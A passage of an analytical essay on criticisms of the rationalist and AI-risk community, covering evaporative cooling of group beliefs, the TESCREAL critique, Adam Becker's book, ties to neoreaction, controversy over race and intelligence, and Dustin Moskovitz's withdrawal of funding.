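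In another essay from that year, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he explained one way the drift happens. Suppose a group has five members who are 90% sure of its doctrine and five who are 50% sure, an average of 70%. Bad news makes everyone ten points less sure, and the five doubters leave. The remaining five average 80%, so the group's average confidence has risen even though every member is less sure than before. The group has also lost the people who would have argued against the doctrine.

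Yudkowsky's essays on cultishness are evidence that he understood the problem, but they did not prevent it, as the history of Leverage Research and the Zizians shows. "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" argues that a group becomes more extreme when its doubters leave, which applies to LessWrong itself whenever a critic like Mark Friedenbach leaves.

### What a likeness can prove

Davis told Metz that the right concepts for a new phenomenon are unlikely to resemble the fears and hopes of old religions. He meant this as a reason to ignore the comparison with religion. But if true ideas about AI would probably not look religious, ideas that do are a little more likely to come from old habits of thought.

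Suppose a reader gives the forecast of disaster a 20% chance. She thinks the people who believe it would form a religion-like movement 60% of the time if it were false. She puts this at 40% if it were true, because they would still be frightened, gather together and treasure the books that warned them. Seeing the movement lowers her estimate to about 14%. She should make this small adjustment only once, however many articles she reads comparing the movement to a religion.

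After 1945 many preachers said the Bible's descriptions of the end of the world referred to the atomic bomb. Their interpretation had no bearing on whether the bomb would work, which it did, and estimating the size of the explosion required physicists rather than scholars of religion.

Geraci makes a better argument against the forecast in *Engineering Prophecies*. He says that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. He also thinks the leap from a machine that answers email to a godlike one is larger than the forecast's supporters admit. The first point takes the outside view, which judges a forecast by the record of similar ones, and it is a reason for a low starting estimate. The second is about the machines themselves, and anyone who wants to reject the forecast eventually has to argue about them.

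### TESCREAL

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to the movement's values and intellectual origins. They see rationalism as part of a larger ideology, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about. Cosmists, in the version Ben Goertzel promotes, look forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space.

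Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and took up transhumanism, which filled what they call "a religion-shaped hole". In the early 2010s they wrote about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of transhumanism's best-known figures. They now describe themself as an "ardent apostate". Having belonged to the movement, they know things about it that most critics don't, though former members are not always its fairest judges.

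Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their main paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and classist attitudes carried over from eugenics into transhumanism, and that AI companies now use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability for the harm their products do.

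The seven movements share people. Yudkowsky came from the Extropians' mailing list, and Goertzel directed research at Yudkowsky's institute. But descent from eugenicists shows little by itself, and the critics need evidence that eugenicist attitudes survive in the movements. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who did much to create modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but that doesn't make statistical tests racist.

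The critics have some evidence. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a message he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated it, but declined to give a view on whether genes contribute to differences between groups. This is much better evidence than anything about Huxley, although it concerns one man rather than all seven movements.

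Brennan answered the paper in an essay, *The TESCREAL Bungle*, and gave RNS the same main objections. One is that the TESCREAL category lumps opponents together. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone, or else build a shell around the Sun to collect its energy while people live for ever without scarcity. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan said.

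Torres replies that the people who want to hurry and the people who want to wait disagree only about timing, and that all of them hope to colonise space and build a civilisation across many galaxies. Torres also counts effective accelerationism, a newer movement for unregulated AI development, as part of the bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym.

A category is useful if it helps people predict something. Someone who knows that a person belongs to the bundle can guess fairly well what that person thinks of living forever or settling other planets, but not whether that person wants to ban the largest AI projects, as Yudkowsky does, or free them from regulation, as Andreessen does. Legislators mostly need to know people's views on AI regulation. Brennan accepts that there is some family resemblance, and says that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

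Torres and Brennan also disagree about what counts as extinction. Torres calls transhumanists like Yudkowsky pro-extinction because they would welcome a future in which enhanced or digital beings replace biological humans. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and thinks a digital copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. Torres thinks the copy would be something else, and that humanity would have died out if no biological humans were left. This is an old philosophical question about personal identity, which facts about Silicon Valley can't settle. Torres's description fits Yudkowsky's early views better than his present ones. When he was young, he asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

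Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI at the Australian National University, told RNS that the theory is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of the history of AI that don't fit it. He thinks few scholars have seriously engaged with it because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the idea is new, that more people are using it, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement they consider dangerous and often racist.

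Torres believes that any attempt to bring about the bundle's utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome would sideline our species. So Torres and Yudkowsky both want the companies to stop building AGI, though Torres rejects the future that Yudkowsky hopes to reach later.

Gebru and Torres's most practical argument doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for, but that nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build tools for defined tasks. Holden Karnofsky had also defended building tools in 2012, and Yudkowsky's claim that there will be only one chance with a superintelligence is also about the limits of testing. AI companies have instead pursued general systems because they sell.

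### Becker's book

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, made similar criticisms for a general audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, makes its believers money, and promises an escape from death and other human limits. He argues that the space empires and endless growth it promises are physically implausible, and that billionaires use the promise to excuse their power.

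The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. He notes that the book opens with Yudkowsky, who told Becker about a future of perfect health and immortality in which it would be modest to imagine mansions with robot servants for everyone.

Becker's argument against endless growth is well supported. Humanity uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. If use grew by 3% a year, people would need the Sun's entire output in a little over a thousand years, and anyone who promises endless growth has to explain what happens after that.

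This argument is a good reply to Kurzweil and to investors who talk about trillions of people living in space. It is a much weaker reply to the fear of extinction, since a machine could kill everyone long before it ran short of sunlight. Becker's argument from interests has a similar limit. It explains why a billionaire would like to hear that technology will save the world, but not why MIRI would ask governments to restrict the chips on which several billionaires' fortunes depend.

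### Neoreaction

The third charge concerns the rationalists' association with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew online from 2007 around Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, wanted a government run like a company, with a chief executive in place of elected leaders. He commented on Overcoming Bias in its early years. Michael Anissimov, once the Singularity Institute's media director, became an advocate of neoreaction. LessWrong's own list of criticisms calls the movement "notoriously adjacent".

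The best-known rationalists publicly rejected neoreaction. After a TechCrunch article linked rationalists with neoreactionaries in November 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that LessWrong was not part of any neoreactionary conspiracy and had always been explicitly in favour of the Enlightenment. A month earlier, Scott Alexander had published his *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. It runs to tens of thousands of words and checks neoreactionary claims, such as the claim that traditional monarchies were safer and more stable than democracies, against historical evidence. Alexander had also written one of the clearest summaries of neoreactionary thought, so some readers probably encountered the ideas through him before reading his rebuttal.

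In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 28 of the 3,060 respondents (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionary. In the 2024 survey of Alexander's readers that Asterisk cites, about 35% chose liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian. Even if the true share of neoreactionaries in 2016 was five times the reported one, it would still have been under 5% of respondents, so the idea that LessWrong was a neoreactionary forum is wrong.

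The figure has other limits. People with unpopular politics may skip the survey or choose a milder label. A count of members doesn't measure how much they write or who listens to them. The figure also can't test the charge, which Asterisk attributes to critics, that the forum is a "trapdoor" through which readers fall into worse movements. Suppose LessWrong had 20,000 regular readers, and 200 of them became neoreactionaries in a movement of 1,000. Critics could then correctly say that a fifth of the movement came from LessWrong, and defenders could correctly say that 99% of its readers never joined.

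### Race and intelligence

The survey also misses people who call themselves liberals and believe that races differ genetically in intelligence, a belief some writers call "human biodiversity". Average test scores differ between groups, but so do schooling, income and health, and geneticists have no good evidence that genes explain the gap.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about the community's attitude to objectionable topics in the New Yorker in July 2020, after Alexander had taken down his blog to stop the New York Times from printing his surname. Lewis-Kraus was fairly sympathetic, but he observed that rationalists take pride in discussing such topics politely, often with monstrous people, and consider this part of who they are.

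David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the singularity hypothesis, has been much harsher. In a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, he collects what rationalists and effective altruists have written about human biodiversity, which he regards as racism presented as science. The most awkward item is an email published in February 2021 by a former friend of Alexander, who said Alexander had sent it to him in 2014. Its writer thought the claims about race were probably at least partly correct and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. If the email is genuine, Alexander's public rejection of neoreaction covered its politics but not everything its supporters believed.

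In June 2024 the Guardian reported that Lighthaven had hosted Manifest, a conference about prediction markets whose speakers included several people known for their views on race and genetics. One was Richard Hanania, who had written for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym years earlier and has since disowned those articles. Manifold, a prediction-market company, organised the event, so the speaker list is weak evidence of what LessWrong's readers believe, though it is better evidence of what the people who run the venue will tolerate.

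Defenders answer that people cannot find out what is true if some questions are forbidden, and that listening to a speaker does not mean agreeing with him. Asterisk adds that any forum open to everybody risks being judged by its worst members. Alexander himself described the weakness of the first argument in 2017, writing that a town that promises never to hold witch-hunts will attract a few principled civil libertarians and a huge number of witches.

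Tolerance also burdens some members more than others. A white programmer can treat the intelligence of black people as an interesting open question for an evening, while a black programmer at the same party has to listen to strangers debate whether she is likely to be stupid, and she may reasonably not come back. If she stays away, the group has fewer people who would notice a bad argument on the subject. This is another example of Yudkowsky's evaporative cooling, though his readers have seldom applied the idea to this case.

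Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding the rationalist community in the months after the Manifest conference. Some members concluded that the conference finally led him to stop, and his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum partly support them. He wrote there that he was concerned about his reputation, but also that controversial grants used up his energy, attention and political influence, which he said were scarcer than his money. He also wrote that he wanted his giving to match his own values again.

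Race cannot be the whole explanation, because at about the same time he withdrew from other unpopular causes, such as the welfare of invertebrates and the moral status of digital minds. Some rationalists thought he was giving in to public pressure and would make other donors more timid. But he had no obligation to fund a community whose judgement he no longer wished to defend. He kept funding research into the dangers of AI, so he had not rejected the forecast.
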